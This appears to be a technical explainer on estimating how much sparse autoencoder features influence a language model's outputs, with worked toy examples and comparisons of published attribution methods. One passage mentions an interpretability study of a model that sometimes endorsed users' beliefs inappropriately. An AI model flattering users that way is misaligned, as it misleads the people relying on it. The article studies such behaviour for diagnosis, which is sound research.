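# Estimating how much a sparse autoencoder feature influences a model's output

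## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what counts as its influence?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned unit is called a feature. Researchers treat features as candidate parts for explaining a model's predictions. For example, one feature might be active on words about cold and freezing, and another on "your" and its translations. Such an explanation needs to cover both when a feature is active and how much it changes the model's output, which is its influence. A researcher can measure influence exactly by removing the feature and running the model again. Doing this for millions of features takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate influence from two numbers that are easier to compute: how active the feature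 is, and how steeply the output changes along the feature's direction.

### From the residual stream to the logits

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

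Every token position has its own residual stream. A layer's feed-forward parts work on each position separately, but its attention parts move information from earlier positions to later ones, so changing the vector at one token can alter a prediction many tokens later.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one raw score per possible next token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

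The gradient of an output number, such as the logit of "Paris", with respect to the residual stream is a vector of the same length as the stream. Each entry is the rate at which the logit would change if the matching entry of the stream rose very slightly. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the gradient as a measure of the model's sensitivity. One backward pass computes all the entries together. The logit's slope along any direction is the dot product of the gradient with that direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Because slopes describe tiny changes, they may not accurately predict the effect of removing a feature, which may be a larger change.

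### What the encoder reads and the decoder writes

Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, say the likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. An SAE is meant to undo this by learning far more directions than the residual stream has dimensions and using only a few of them for each token.

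In the notation of Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, an SAE takes a residual stream vector x and computes

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a weight matrix, adds a bias, and applies an activation function σ that leaves most entries of z at zero. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Entry z_i is the activation of feature i. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each activation by that feature's row of W_dec, sums the results, and adds a bias. Row i of W_dec is feature i's decoder direction, written d_i below. Training pushes x̂ toward x and, in the basic version, penalizes the total size of the activations so that few features are active at once.

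Liu and Deng treat a feature as a pair, made up of an encoder column and a decoder direction. Many researchers identify a feature with its decoder direction alone, but the pair is more useful for studying influence. The encoder column determines which model states activate the feature and how strongly. The decoder direction determines what the active feature contributes to the residual stream. "Contributes" is slightly figurative, because researchers train the SAE on a finished model that runs without it, and the decoder describes part of a vector that is already there.

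As a toy example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and the autoencoder has three features, with decoder directions d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder columns are the same three vectors, with biases of −4, −4 and 0, and the decoder bias is zero. For x = (3.4, 3.7), the encoder's values before the ReLU are −0.6, −0.3 and 5.0, so z = (0, 0, 5) and only the third feature is active. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

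The rebuilt vector (3, 4) is close to x, with a reconstruction error of e = x − x̂ = (0.4, −0.3). How a researcher treats e affects what an experiment measures. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend separating the effect of an edit from the damage that imperfect reconstruction does. Researchers can do this by changing only the feature's part of x and leaving e in place. Deleting the third feature then takes x from (3.4, 3.7) to (0.4, −0.3). Replacing x with the SAE's output without that feature would give (0, 0), which removes the error along with the feature and mixes the two effects.

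### An activation needs a scale

The third feature contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the stream. An SAE that doubled the direction to (1.2, 1.6) and halved the activation to 2.5 would contribute the same vector, so the reconstruction would not change. An activation of 5 therefore doesn't determine the size of a feature's contribution unless the length of the direction is also specified.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that training on squared reconstruction error does not fix the scale of the decoder directions. A penalty on activation size makes the problem worse, because training can lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations, with no gain in sparsity. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder direction at length one. Another is to rescale after training, as He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did in *Llama Scope* for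 256 SAEs on the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They divided each decoder direction by its length and multiplied the matching encoder weights and bias by the same length. This multiplies each activation by that length, so the activation alone gives the magnitude of the feature's contribution.

From here on, "activation" means the coefficient of a decoder direction of length one. Published numbers need to be checked for this convention because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues warn, equal coefficients in two dictionaries may not be equal interventions. Even with unit-length directions, activations are not always comparable. An activation of 5 contributes a vector of length 5, which is half the length of a stream vector of length 10 but a fortieth the length of one of length 200.

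### Influence is a difference between two runs

A feature's influence is the output with the feature present minus the output after an intervention that removes it. Each feature has a separate influence value for every choice of output, intervention and token position, and these values can differ a lot.

A standard test prompt in this field is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "Mary", "John" and "the", with logits of 3, 2 and 1, and that removing some feature lowers the logits of both names by 1.

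| Output | With the feature | Without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 66.5% | 57.6% | +8.9 points |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.41 | −0.55 | +0.14 |
| Loss (negative log-probability) | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.14 |

This feature promotes names in general, without favoring the correct one. It therefore has no influence on the logit difference but some on the other outputs. Its influence on the loss has the opposite sign because a lower loss means a better prediction. All of these figures are correct, but they measure the feature's influence on different outputs.

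*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is a guide to experiments that overwrite a model's internal values. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. It isolates the choice under study and is close to linear in the residual stream, but it also rises when an edit only lowers the wrong answer's logit. A single logit has an arbitrary baseline, because adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Log-probability flattens out once the model is nearly certain. Probability is the most misleading measure, because the same increase in a logit can change it by very little or by a lot. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to about 88%, but a token that starts at 0.2% only reaches about 1.5%.

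Measuring influence also requires choosing an intervention. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which subtracts z_i d_i from the residual stream, and the later layers run on the result. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over some body of text, so it subtracts only the excess over that average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the usual argument for mean ablation: the zero point is arbitrary for most internal quantities, and zeroing can push a model far from its normal states, while replacing a value with its mean deletes only the information that varies across the chosen texts.

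The first of these complaints is weaker for SAE features, since training makes most features zero most of the time. The difference between the two ablations depends on how often the feature is active. If a feature has an activation of 5 on one token in a thousand and zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.005, and the two ablations are practically the same. If a feature has a mean activation of 20 and an activation of 22 on the token of interest, zero ablation removes 22 units and mean ablation removes 2. A researcher could reasonably report either a large or a small influence for the second feature, as long as they state the baseline.

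Steering adds a chosen multiple of the decoder direction to the stream. Adding −z_i times the direction is the same as zero ablation, but researchers mostly use steering to push a feature well beyond its normal level or to switch it on where it was off. Templeton (2026), a later edition of a 2024 study, reports that features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet can steer the model's behavior in ways that fit the features' interpretations. This is evidence of what a feature can do, but on a prompt where the feature is inactive, its influence under zero ablation is exactly zero, even if steering with it would have a dramatic effect.

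The last choice is which token positions to edit. A feature has a separate activation at every token, and the output being measured often comes at the end of the prompt, many tokens after the feature was active. Editing one position measures the contribution of the feature's activation at that position, while editing all positions at once measures its total contribution. The total need not equal the sum of the single-position effects, because later layers can combine information from several positions. Averaging over positions can also make a strong influence look small. If a feature's influence is 0.8 at one token of a 40-token prompt and zero at the rest, the average is 0.02.

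Reasonable definitions of a feature's influence can differ widely, as two recent studies show. Liu and Deng zero-ablate a feature on the prompt that activates it most strongly, and record the change in the logit of the token most associated with it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, starts from a whole completion that shows some unwanted behavior. It defines a feature's effect as the rise in the completion's loss under mean ablation, and averages over all the tokens of the prompt. It also uses the projection of the full stream vector onto the feature's decoder direction in place of the encoder's activation. In the toy case above, the first feature has an activation of 0 but a projection of 3.4, because the third feature's direction and the reconstruction error both have components along the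 first feature's direction. The projection therefore counts everything in the stream vector that lies along a feature's direction, including what the SAE assigned to other features.

### Why nobody measures every feature

Each exact measurement needs its own forward pass, a run of the model from the edited layer to the output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically work with an SAE of 2 million features and judge that a separate pass for each one would take too much computation. Other SAEs are larger, with up to 16 million features for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, according to He and colleagues.

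The number of model runs needed depends on the intervention. Zero-ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so only active features need a run. With 50 active features at each of 200 tokens, editing one feature at one token at a time takes 10,000 runs for a single prompt, which is tedious but possible. Mean ablation and interventions on projections require runs for inactive features too, because an inactive feature still differs from its average and projections are rarely exactly zero. With 2 million features and 200 tokens, that makes 400 million runs per prompt, and studying a behavior takes many prompts.

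Gradients make it possible to estimate every feature's influence at once. One forward pass and one backward pass give the slope of the output along each feature's decoder direction at every token. Multiplying that slope by the feature's activation, or by the difference between that activation and its mean, gives the estimate.

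## How is influence calculated from activation and output weights?

The simplest slope to compute comes from the model's weights. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a feature's contribution z_i d_i is still one term of the sum when the stream reaches the unembedding. Multiplying that term by the unembedding gives the feature's direct logit attribution, which is the amount the feature adds to each logit without passing through later layers. Later layers may also respond to the feature, and estimates that include their responses use the gradient instead of the unembedding.

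### The direct path to a logit

Between the last layer and the unembedding, the model normalizes the final vector. It divides every entry by one number s, usually the root mean square of the entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The learned constants are the same on every prompt, so researchers can multiply them into the unembedding in advance. Let u be the resulting vector for one token, such as "Paris". If x is the vector just before normalization, then, apart from constants that do not depend on the prompt,

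logit = (x · u) / s

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the vector that an SAE takes in as an exact sum of the features' contributions, the decoder bias b and the reconstruction error e. Substituting that sum for x gives

logit = Σ z_i (d_i · u) / s + (b · u) / s + (e · u) / s

The terms add up to the logit exactly, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Feature i's direct weight on the token is (d_i · u) / s, and multiplying this weight by the feature's activation gives its direct logit attribution.

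The toy autoencoder from the previous section illustrates this sum. There, x was (3.4, 3.7), only the third feature was active, contributing (3, 4), the error was (0.4, −0.3) and the bias was zero. Suppose this x is the final vector and u = (1, 2). The root mean square of x is about 3.55, so the feature contributes (3 + 8) / 3.55 = 3.10 to the logit and the error contributes (0.4 − 0.6) / 3.55 = −0.06. These add up to 3.04, the logit the model computes directly from x.

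This works only while s stays fixed, and s depends on the whole vector, including the feature. Deleting the feature leaves (0.4, −0.3), whose root mean square is 0.35, and the logit becomes −0.57. The feature's influence is therefore 3.61, not 3.10. The toy case exaggerates the problem because one feature makes up almost all of the vector. In a vector of length 100, removing a contribution of length 5 at right angles to the rest changes the length by about 0.1%.

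An SAE is usually placed in a middle layer, so the formula has an extra term for each update added by a later layer, but the feature's own term does not change. However, the unembedding uses only the stream at the token where the model makes its prediction. A feature that was active only ten tokens earlier has no direct path to that prediction, so its direct logit attribution is zero even if the feature is important to the prediction.

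The same arithmetic works for a logit difference. To find a feature's direct effect on the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit, a researcher subtracts the unembedding vector for "John" from the one for "Mary" and uses the result as u.

For some SAEs, the calculation needs an extra matrix. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of attention heads before the attention layer's last weight matrix mixes them into the residual stream. A decoder direction from these SAEs has to be multiplied by that matrix before the unembedding. One of their features, from the last layer of a two-layer model, is active when "board" has followed the current word earlier in the text. Its largest direct weight is on "board". When they ablated the feature on the tokens where it was active, 82% of the total rise in loss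 came from places where "board" was the correct next token. The direct weight matched the feature's main effect here, but the feature was in the last layer, where little computation remains that could alter that effect.

Suppose two features are both active at the token where the model makes its prediction. Feature A has an activation of 12 and a direct weight of 0.05 on "Paris", so it contributes 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 to the "Paris" logit. Feature B has an activation of 0.8 and a direct weight of 3, so it contributes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. B contributes four times as much as A even though A's activation is fifteen times as large.

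### Including the later layers

Let f be any output number, such as a logit or a loss, considered as a function of the stream vector x at the SAE's layer and at one token. Zero ablation moves x to x − z_i d_i. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats f as having a constant slope near x, predicts the output after that move:

f(x − z_i d_i) ≈ f(x) − z_i (g · d_i)

Here g is the gradient of f at x. Subtracting this prediction from f(x) gives

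influence ≈ z_i (g · d_i)

A feature's attribution is z_i (g · d_i), where z_i is its activation and g · d_i is its output sensitivity. For mean ablation, the formula uses the activation minus its average in place of z_i.

The gradient covers every route from the SAE's layer to the output, because the backward pass multiplies the slopes along each route and adds the products. One route is the residual stream itself. If no later layer responded to the feature and s stayed fixed, g would equal u / s and the attribution would equal the direct logit attribution. The other routes run through attention and feed-forward layers. Attention can carry a feature's effect from an early token to a later one, so a feature with no direct path to the prediction can still have a large attribution.

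Suppose feature B has a direct weight of 3 but an output sensitivity of 2.0. Its total attribution is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6. The direct path contributes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the later layers subtract 0.8. A feed-forward layer might respond to B by adding a vector that lowers the logit of "Paris". Later layers can also strengthen a feature's effect or reverse its sign.

The 2.4 is an exact share of the logit for a given s, while the 1.6 is a prediction of what removing B would do. That prediction is accurate only if the slope stays about the same while B's activation falls from 0.8 to zero.

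### What could cause an output and what did

Ranking features by output sensitivity alone gives a different list from ranking them by attribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the gradient as a way to find features that *could* cause a completion and attribution as a way to find features that *did*. Suppose a feature C has an output sensitivity of 5 and an activation of zero. C ranks first by gradient, ahead of B at 2.0, and steering with C might be a good way to push the model toward "Paris". But because C was inactive on this prompt, its attribution under zero ablation is 5 × 0 = 0, while B's is 1.6.

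For the same reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing attributions on completions that the model sampled itself, rather than on text written by a researcher or another model. The gradient of the loss can be computed for any text, but if the model did not write the text, its active features did not cause it, and the attribution only shows which of them made the text more or less likely.

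The distinction is less sharp with a mean baseline. If a feature's average activation is 2 and its activation on the current prompt is 0, its difference from the baseline is −2. With an output sensitivity of −1, its attribution is +2, because the output is higher than it would be if the feature had its usual activation. Here, saying that the feature "did" cause the output refers to the effect of its absence.

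### Three published estimates

All published versions multiply a slope by an amount of change, but they differ in which slope and which change they use. Marks and colleagues applied the estimate to SAE features in 2024, adapting attribution patching, which others had used on larger model components. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called GradSAE. Dupre la Tour and Mossing published OpenAI's version in December 2025.

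| Estimate | Output | Amount of change | Vector that later layers receive | Combination over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Usually a contrast between two answers | Activation on a second prompt, or zero, minus activation | Original | Matched by position, or summed |
| Shu and colleagues | Logits of the model's answer | Activation | SAE reconstruction | Averaged |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Loss on a completion | Projection minus average projection | Original | Averaged |

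Marks and colleagues often work with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They estimate what would happen if a feature took the activation it has on the second prompt while the model ran on the first:

estimated effect = (g · d_i) (z_i on the second prompt − z_i on the first)

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 0 on "teacher" and 4 on "teachers", and an output sensitivity of 0.5. Swapping its activation on the first prompt for its activation on the second has an estimated effect of 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2.0 in favor of "are". The feature would score zero under ablation because it is already inactive on the first prompt. A feature for occupations with an activation of 6 on both prompts has an estimated effect of zero because the swap doesn't change its activation.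 Two forward passes and one backward pass give these estimates for every feature.

When there is no second prompt, Marks and colleagues set the activation to zero. They subtract the original run from the edited one, so a feature that supports the output gets a negative score, the opposite of the sign convention used here. They also treat the reconstruction error as one more component with its own score. Keeping the error leaves the model's output unchanged until they edit something. The error accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the vectors they studied in Pythia-70M, a small open model. In most of their experiments, they replaced the single slope with integrated gradients, an average of slopes at several points along the change.

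GradSAE, the simplest of the three, multiplies gradient by activation, with a baseline of zero. Shu and colleagues keep only the features with a positive score. They pass the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers without its error, so their gradients describe a slightly altered model. If the error matters for a prediction, the gradient at the reconstruction may differ from the gradient at the original vector.

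GradSAE's derivation also has a gap. It takes the Taylor expansion around the state in which the feature is already zero, which calls for the slope at that state, but its formula uses the slope at the feature's actual activation. The two slopes are equal if the output is linear in the activation, but otherwise they can be far apart. For example, if an output equals the square of the activation and the activation is 3, removing the feature lowers the output by 9. The estimate is 0 with the slope at zero (0 × 3) and 18 with the slope at 3 (6 × 3). Expanding around the actual activation, as in the derivation above, justifies GradSAE's formula but does not make the estimate more accurate.

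Dupre la Tour and Mossing start from the loss on a completion. With x_t as the stream vector at token t of the prompt, x̄ as its average over many prompts and g_t as the gradient of the loss, their estimate is

δ_i,t = −(g_t · d_i) ((x_t − x̄) · d_i)

The attribution has a minus sign because the output is a loss. If the slope of the loss along a feature's direction is −0.4 and the vector extends 3 units further along that direction than average, the attribution is 1.2. Moving the vector back to its average along that direction should raise the loss by about 1.2, which means the feature supported the completion.

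### When a projection and an activation disagree

The OpenAI formula uses the projection x · d_i where the other two use the encoder's activation z_i. The exact sum from earlier gives the gap between them. Taking the dot product of every term with d_i, which has length one, gives

x · d_i = z_i + Σ z_j (d_j · d_i) + b · d_i + e · d_i

with the sum running over the other features. The projection equals the activation when the other active features, the bias and the error are all at right angles to d_i, or when their overlaps happen to cancel.

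In the toy autoencoder, the third feature has an activation of 5 and a projection of 5.0, because it is the only active feature and the error is at right angles to it. The first feature is inactive but has a projection of 3.4, of which 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 comes from the third feature and 0.4 from the error. A projection can be smaller than the activation. For example, a feature with an activation of 5 has a projection of 5 − 10 × 0.3 = 2 if another feature has an activation of 10 and an overlap of −0.3 with it.

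Subtracting the average projection removes the bias and any overlap present on every prompt, but not overlap specific to the current prompt. Suppose the first feature in the toy example has an average projection of 1.0, and the log-probability rises by 0.5 per unit along its direction. The OpenAI formula gives the feature an attribution of 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, while an estimate based on its activation, with a baseline of zero, gives 0.

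Both numbers can be correct because they predict the results of different experiments. The activation-based estimate predicts the effect of subtracting one feature's contribution. The projection-based estimate predicts the effect of resetting everything along a direction to its average, including other features' contributions to it. Projections can detect a concept that is present but too weak to pass the encoder's threshold. Their drawback is that a feature can get a high score because a similar feature is active.

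Projection-based scores also cannot be read as percentages of an output, because the projections do not add up to x. Activations times decoder directions, plus the bias and the error, equal x exactly. Adding the toy example's three projections gives (3.4, 0) + (0, 3.7) + (3, 4) = (6.4, 7.7), which is about twice x. This matters little when the aim is to find the top features for further testing, which is how Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the scores.

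### Averaging over tokens and subtracting completions

Ranking features requires combining their attributions across tokens. First-order estimates can be added because each is a slope times a change, but the sum ignores interactions between tokens. Sums and averages rank features identically when all prompts have the same length, but the rankings can differ when lengths vary. Averaging shrinks a single-token effect more in a longer prompt, so it favors features that act throughout a prompt, while summing gives that effect the same weight at any prompt length. With both methods, a feature that raises the output at one token and lowers it at another can score near zero.

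Marks and colleagues keep the scores at each token position separate when their prompts follow a template. For example, if the subject of the sentence is always the second word, they average the second-word scores over all prompts. In ordinary text, the tenth token plays a different role in each prompt, so they sum the scores over positions within each prompt and then average over prompts.

Even a well-averaged attribution may reveal little about a behavior. A feature that makes the model write fluent English raises the probability of any English completion, so it gets a high score on a harmful completion and on a harmless one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing deal with this by sampling two completions of the same prompt, C with the unwanted behavior and C′ without it, and subtracting:

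difference for feature i = average over t of δ_i,t for C − average over t of δ_i,t for C′

If the fluency feature scores 0.9 on both completions, C and C′, its difference is zero. A feature that scores 0.5 on C and −0.3 on C′ has a difference of 0.8.

The two completions share their prompt, and a language model computes its vectors at the prompt's tokens before it has produced any of the completion. The factor (x_t − x̄) · d_i is therefore identical for C and C′, and the subtraction only affects the slopes:

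difference for feature i = average over t of −((g_t − g′_t) · d_i) ((x_t − x̄) · d_i)

where g′_t is the gradient of the loss on C′. This is the attribution of a single output, the log-probability of C minus that of C′. It extends the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from single tokens to whole completions. The prompt pairs of Marks and colleagues work the other way around. They keep one output and its slope and compare two activations, so they pick out features that respond to a change in the prompt. Completion pairs pick out features that favor one continuation of a fixed prompt.

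Two completions usually differ in more than the behavior under study, and other differences, such as topic, tone or length, can affect the result for a single pair. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over many pairs to reduce these effects, using 35 pairs in a study of a model trained on inaccurate health information and 148 in a study of a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. In each study they kept the 100 features with the largest differences and then tested them by steering. Averaging reduces the effect of accidental differences, but not of differences that consistently accompany the behavior. If the unwanted completions are consistently more emotional, for example, features for emotional language will also score highly.

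### Freezing attention and normalization

Direct logit attribution computes a feature's influence exactly, but only along one path to the output, while the full gradient approximates its influence along all paths. An intermediate method computes influence exactly along many paths by holding fixed the parts of the model that would make them nonlinear.

An attention head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much it takes from each earlier token. It then multiplies the vectors at those tokens by a matrix and adds their weighted sum to the current token's stream. The pattern depends nonlinearly on the stream, but once it is fixed, the rest of the head is linear. Normalization is also linear once its scale is fixed. Kissane and colleagues use both facts to trace an attention feature's value back to earlier tokens and earlier features. For the prompt "Amanda Heyman,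 professional photographer. She", they traced a feature active at "She" back to the token "anda" and to features there for the name "Amanda" and for names ending in "anda". They could not continue through feed-forward layers, because those layers stay nonlinear even when attention and normalization are fixed.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at "France" in the prompt "The capital of France is". A later head at "is" puts a weight of 0.6 on "France", and its matrix turns the feature's decoder direction into a vector with a direct weight of 1.5 on "Paris". This path contributes 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8 to the "Paris" logit. Longer paths have more factors, with a factor of one for each layer that the contribution crosses in the residual stream alone. The total frozen-path attribution is the sum over all paths, which a single backward pass computes when the frozen parts are treated as constants.

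For feature B, the routes might divide as follows. The first and last rows repeat the earlier numbers, and the split in the middle is invented.

| Route | Slope | Contribution at activation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream only | 3.00 | 2.4 |
| Attention with frozen patterns | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward layers, and changes in patterns and scales | −1.25 | −1.0 |
| All routes | 2.00 | 1.6 |

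A frozen-path method reports 2.6 for B, the sum of the first two rows.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, uses transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder also has sparse features with encoder and decoder directions, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct its own input. In the study's preferred version, a feature can add to the outputs of several later layers. The transcoder's features replace the feed-forward layers, and a correction for each prompt adds back whatever they fail to predict. With attention patterns and normalization scales also frozen, the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that determines whether each feature is active.

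The direct effect of one feature on another, or on a logit, is then the first feature's activation times the total weight of all the linear paths between them. The direct effects on a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold, just as the terms of direct logit attribution add up to a logit. Computing these effects takes a backward pass for each feature whose inputs a researcher wants to know, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* performs this calculation for models that already have trained transcoders.

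Freezing the normalization scale can matter even at the last layer. In the toy example, the third feature's true influence is 3.61. Its attribution is 3.10 with the scale frozen, but 0.09 when the gradient is taken with the scale left free. The feature makes up nearly all of x, so a small change in its activation mostly changes the length of x, which does not affect the normalized vector. Removing the feature altogether also changes the direction of x, and this effect is not reflected in the gradient at x.

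A low attribution computed with attention frozen is weak evidence that a feature is unimportant, because the feature may matter mainly by changing which tokens an attention head attends to. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly completed with "DAG". In their analysis, the word "National" had very little effect on the answer. They suspect that its main role was to shape the attention patterns, which their method holds fixed.

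Experiments that appear to confirm these attributions are also easy to overrate. Ameisen and colleagues test their attributions by changing a feature's activation while keeping the attention patterns frozen. They point out that this almost guarantees the predicted direct effects, since the experiment and the prediction use the same fixed weights. The informative part of the test is whether the change then spreads through further features to the output as the attributions imply.

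## How can a weakly active feature change a prediction strongly?

A feature's attribution is its activation times the output's sensitivity to it, so a weakly active feature can have a large effect where the output changes steeply along its decoder direction. Activation data can also make a feature look weaker than it is. If a feature is active on only a few tokens, its average activation over all tokens is small, even if it strongly affects the output on those few. And if a feature stays inactive on some texts that contain its concept, a record of its activity understates how widely the concept matters to the model.

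### A small edit in a steep direction

An edit's effect depends heavily on its direction as well as its length. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to the internal states of GPT-2, a small language model, and measured the change in loss. The length of the added vector correlated only weakly with that change, and the effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. The first-order estimate, which uses the gradient, correlated more strongly, especially in later layers and for small edits. From layer 3 onward, the loss was also steeper along the difference between two real activation vectors than along random directions. Such differences should be combinations of feature directions, so this suggests that the loss is unusually steep along feature directions.

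In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method called FDFI had already selected 39 features for the task of naming a country's language and ranked them by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's output across prompts. Guo and colleagues then zero-ablated one feature at a time at every token except the first.

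| | Feature ranked 1st | Feature ranked 23rd |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the edit | 97.0 | 24.2 |
| Probability of "Turkish" after ablation | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Change in log-probability, in standard deviations | +0.015 | +0.201 |
| Change predicted from the gradient | +0.012 | +0.224 |

Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", although the edit was four times as long as the one that removed the 23rd-ranked feature. Per unit of length, removing the 23rd-ranked feature changed the log-probability more than 50 times as much. The probability rose in both cases, so both features had been lowering it, and their influence is negative in the sign convention used here.

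The same two features had smaller effects on two other prompts. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 on a prompt about Lebanon, and the probability of "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 on a prompt about Italy. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed neither probability by more than about 0.0001. None of these ablations changed the model's top answer.

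Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their aggregate results. They considered only tasks where a set of features chosen by attribution had a larger combined effect than a set chosen by FDFI, and only one pairing of model and task qualified. The example is good evidence that a short edit can have a larger effect than a long one, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Strong on a few tokens

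In one of the SAEs that Olmo and colleagues trained on GPT-2, with 32 active features per token, the median feature was active on 0.43% of tokens. If such a feature has an activation of 10 whenever it is active, its average over all tokens is 0.043. A feature with a constant activation of 0.1 has more than twice that average, although its activation is only a hundredth of the first feature's when both are active.

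Averaging over tokens also makes influence look smaller, as in the earlier example of an effect of 0.8 at one token out of 40. Reporting how often a feature is active and its typical activation when active is more informative. Averages can mislead further if the output is most sensitive to the feature on the tokens where it is active, because multiplying average activation by average sensitivity misses this overlap.

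Looking at a single token carries a similar risk. Guo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the model's output from a feature's direction at the last token of the prompt, and used it to predict the effect of zero ablation. For about a third of the feature-task pairs they examined in GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the regression predicted almost no change although the attribution was not negligible. Nearly all of these features were never active at the last token. They were active earlier in the prompt, and attention could carry their effect forward. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 4% of pairs showed this mismatch, but there were just 23 pairs.

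### Inactive where the concept is present

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it, which leaves out texts on which the feature is inactive. So even if every text they read is about watermelons, the feature may be inactive on other texts that mention watermelons.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define feature sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. This is unrelated to output sensitivity, which is a slope. They measure it in four steps:

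1. They search 2 million tokens of text for places where the feature is active and collect 15 short excerpts, 10 of them with the highest activations.
2. They show these excerpts to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask it for 10 new texts with the same property.
3. They run the new texts through the original model and its SAE.
4. They report the fraction of new texts on which the feature is active.

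The writing model gets no verbal description of the feature, because a description can be too broad, and a low score might then only mean that the description was wrong. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They excluded features that were too rare or that stopped activating when the surrounding text was cut short, which left 2,061. Most of these scored well on sensitivity. However, of the 1,347 features that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. Low sensitivity therefore affects a small minority of interpretable features, at least among the common and fairly simple ones that passed the filter.

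A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, human judges compared new texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated to the feature, which suggests that low scores were usually due to the features rather than to poor imitations.

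Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. Sensitivity also fell with size in seven SAE designs trained on two models. One known cause is absorption. For example, when one feature stands for mathematics and another for algebra, training for sparsity can leave the mathematics feature inactive on algebra texts because the algebra feature alone is enough to rebuild the vector.

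Absorption can hide influence when the two features' decoder directions overlap. If the overlap is 0.6 and the algebra feature has an activation of 10, the algebra feature adds 6 units to the stream along the mathematics direction, even though the mathematics feature is inactive. If the output rises by 0.5 per unit in that direction, those 6 units add about 3 to the output, while the mathematics feature's attribution is zero.

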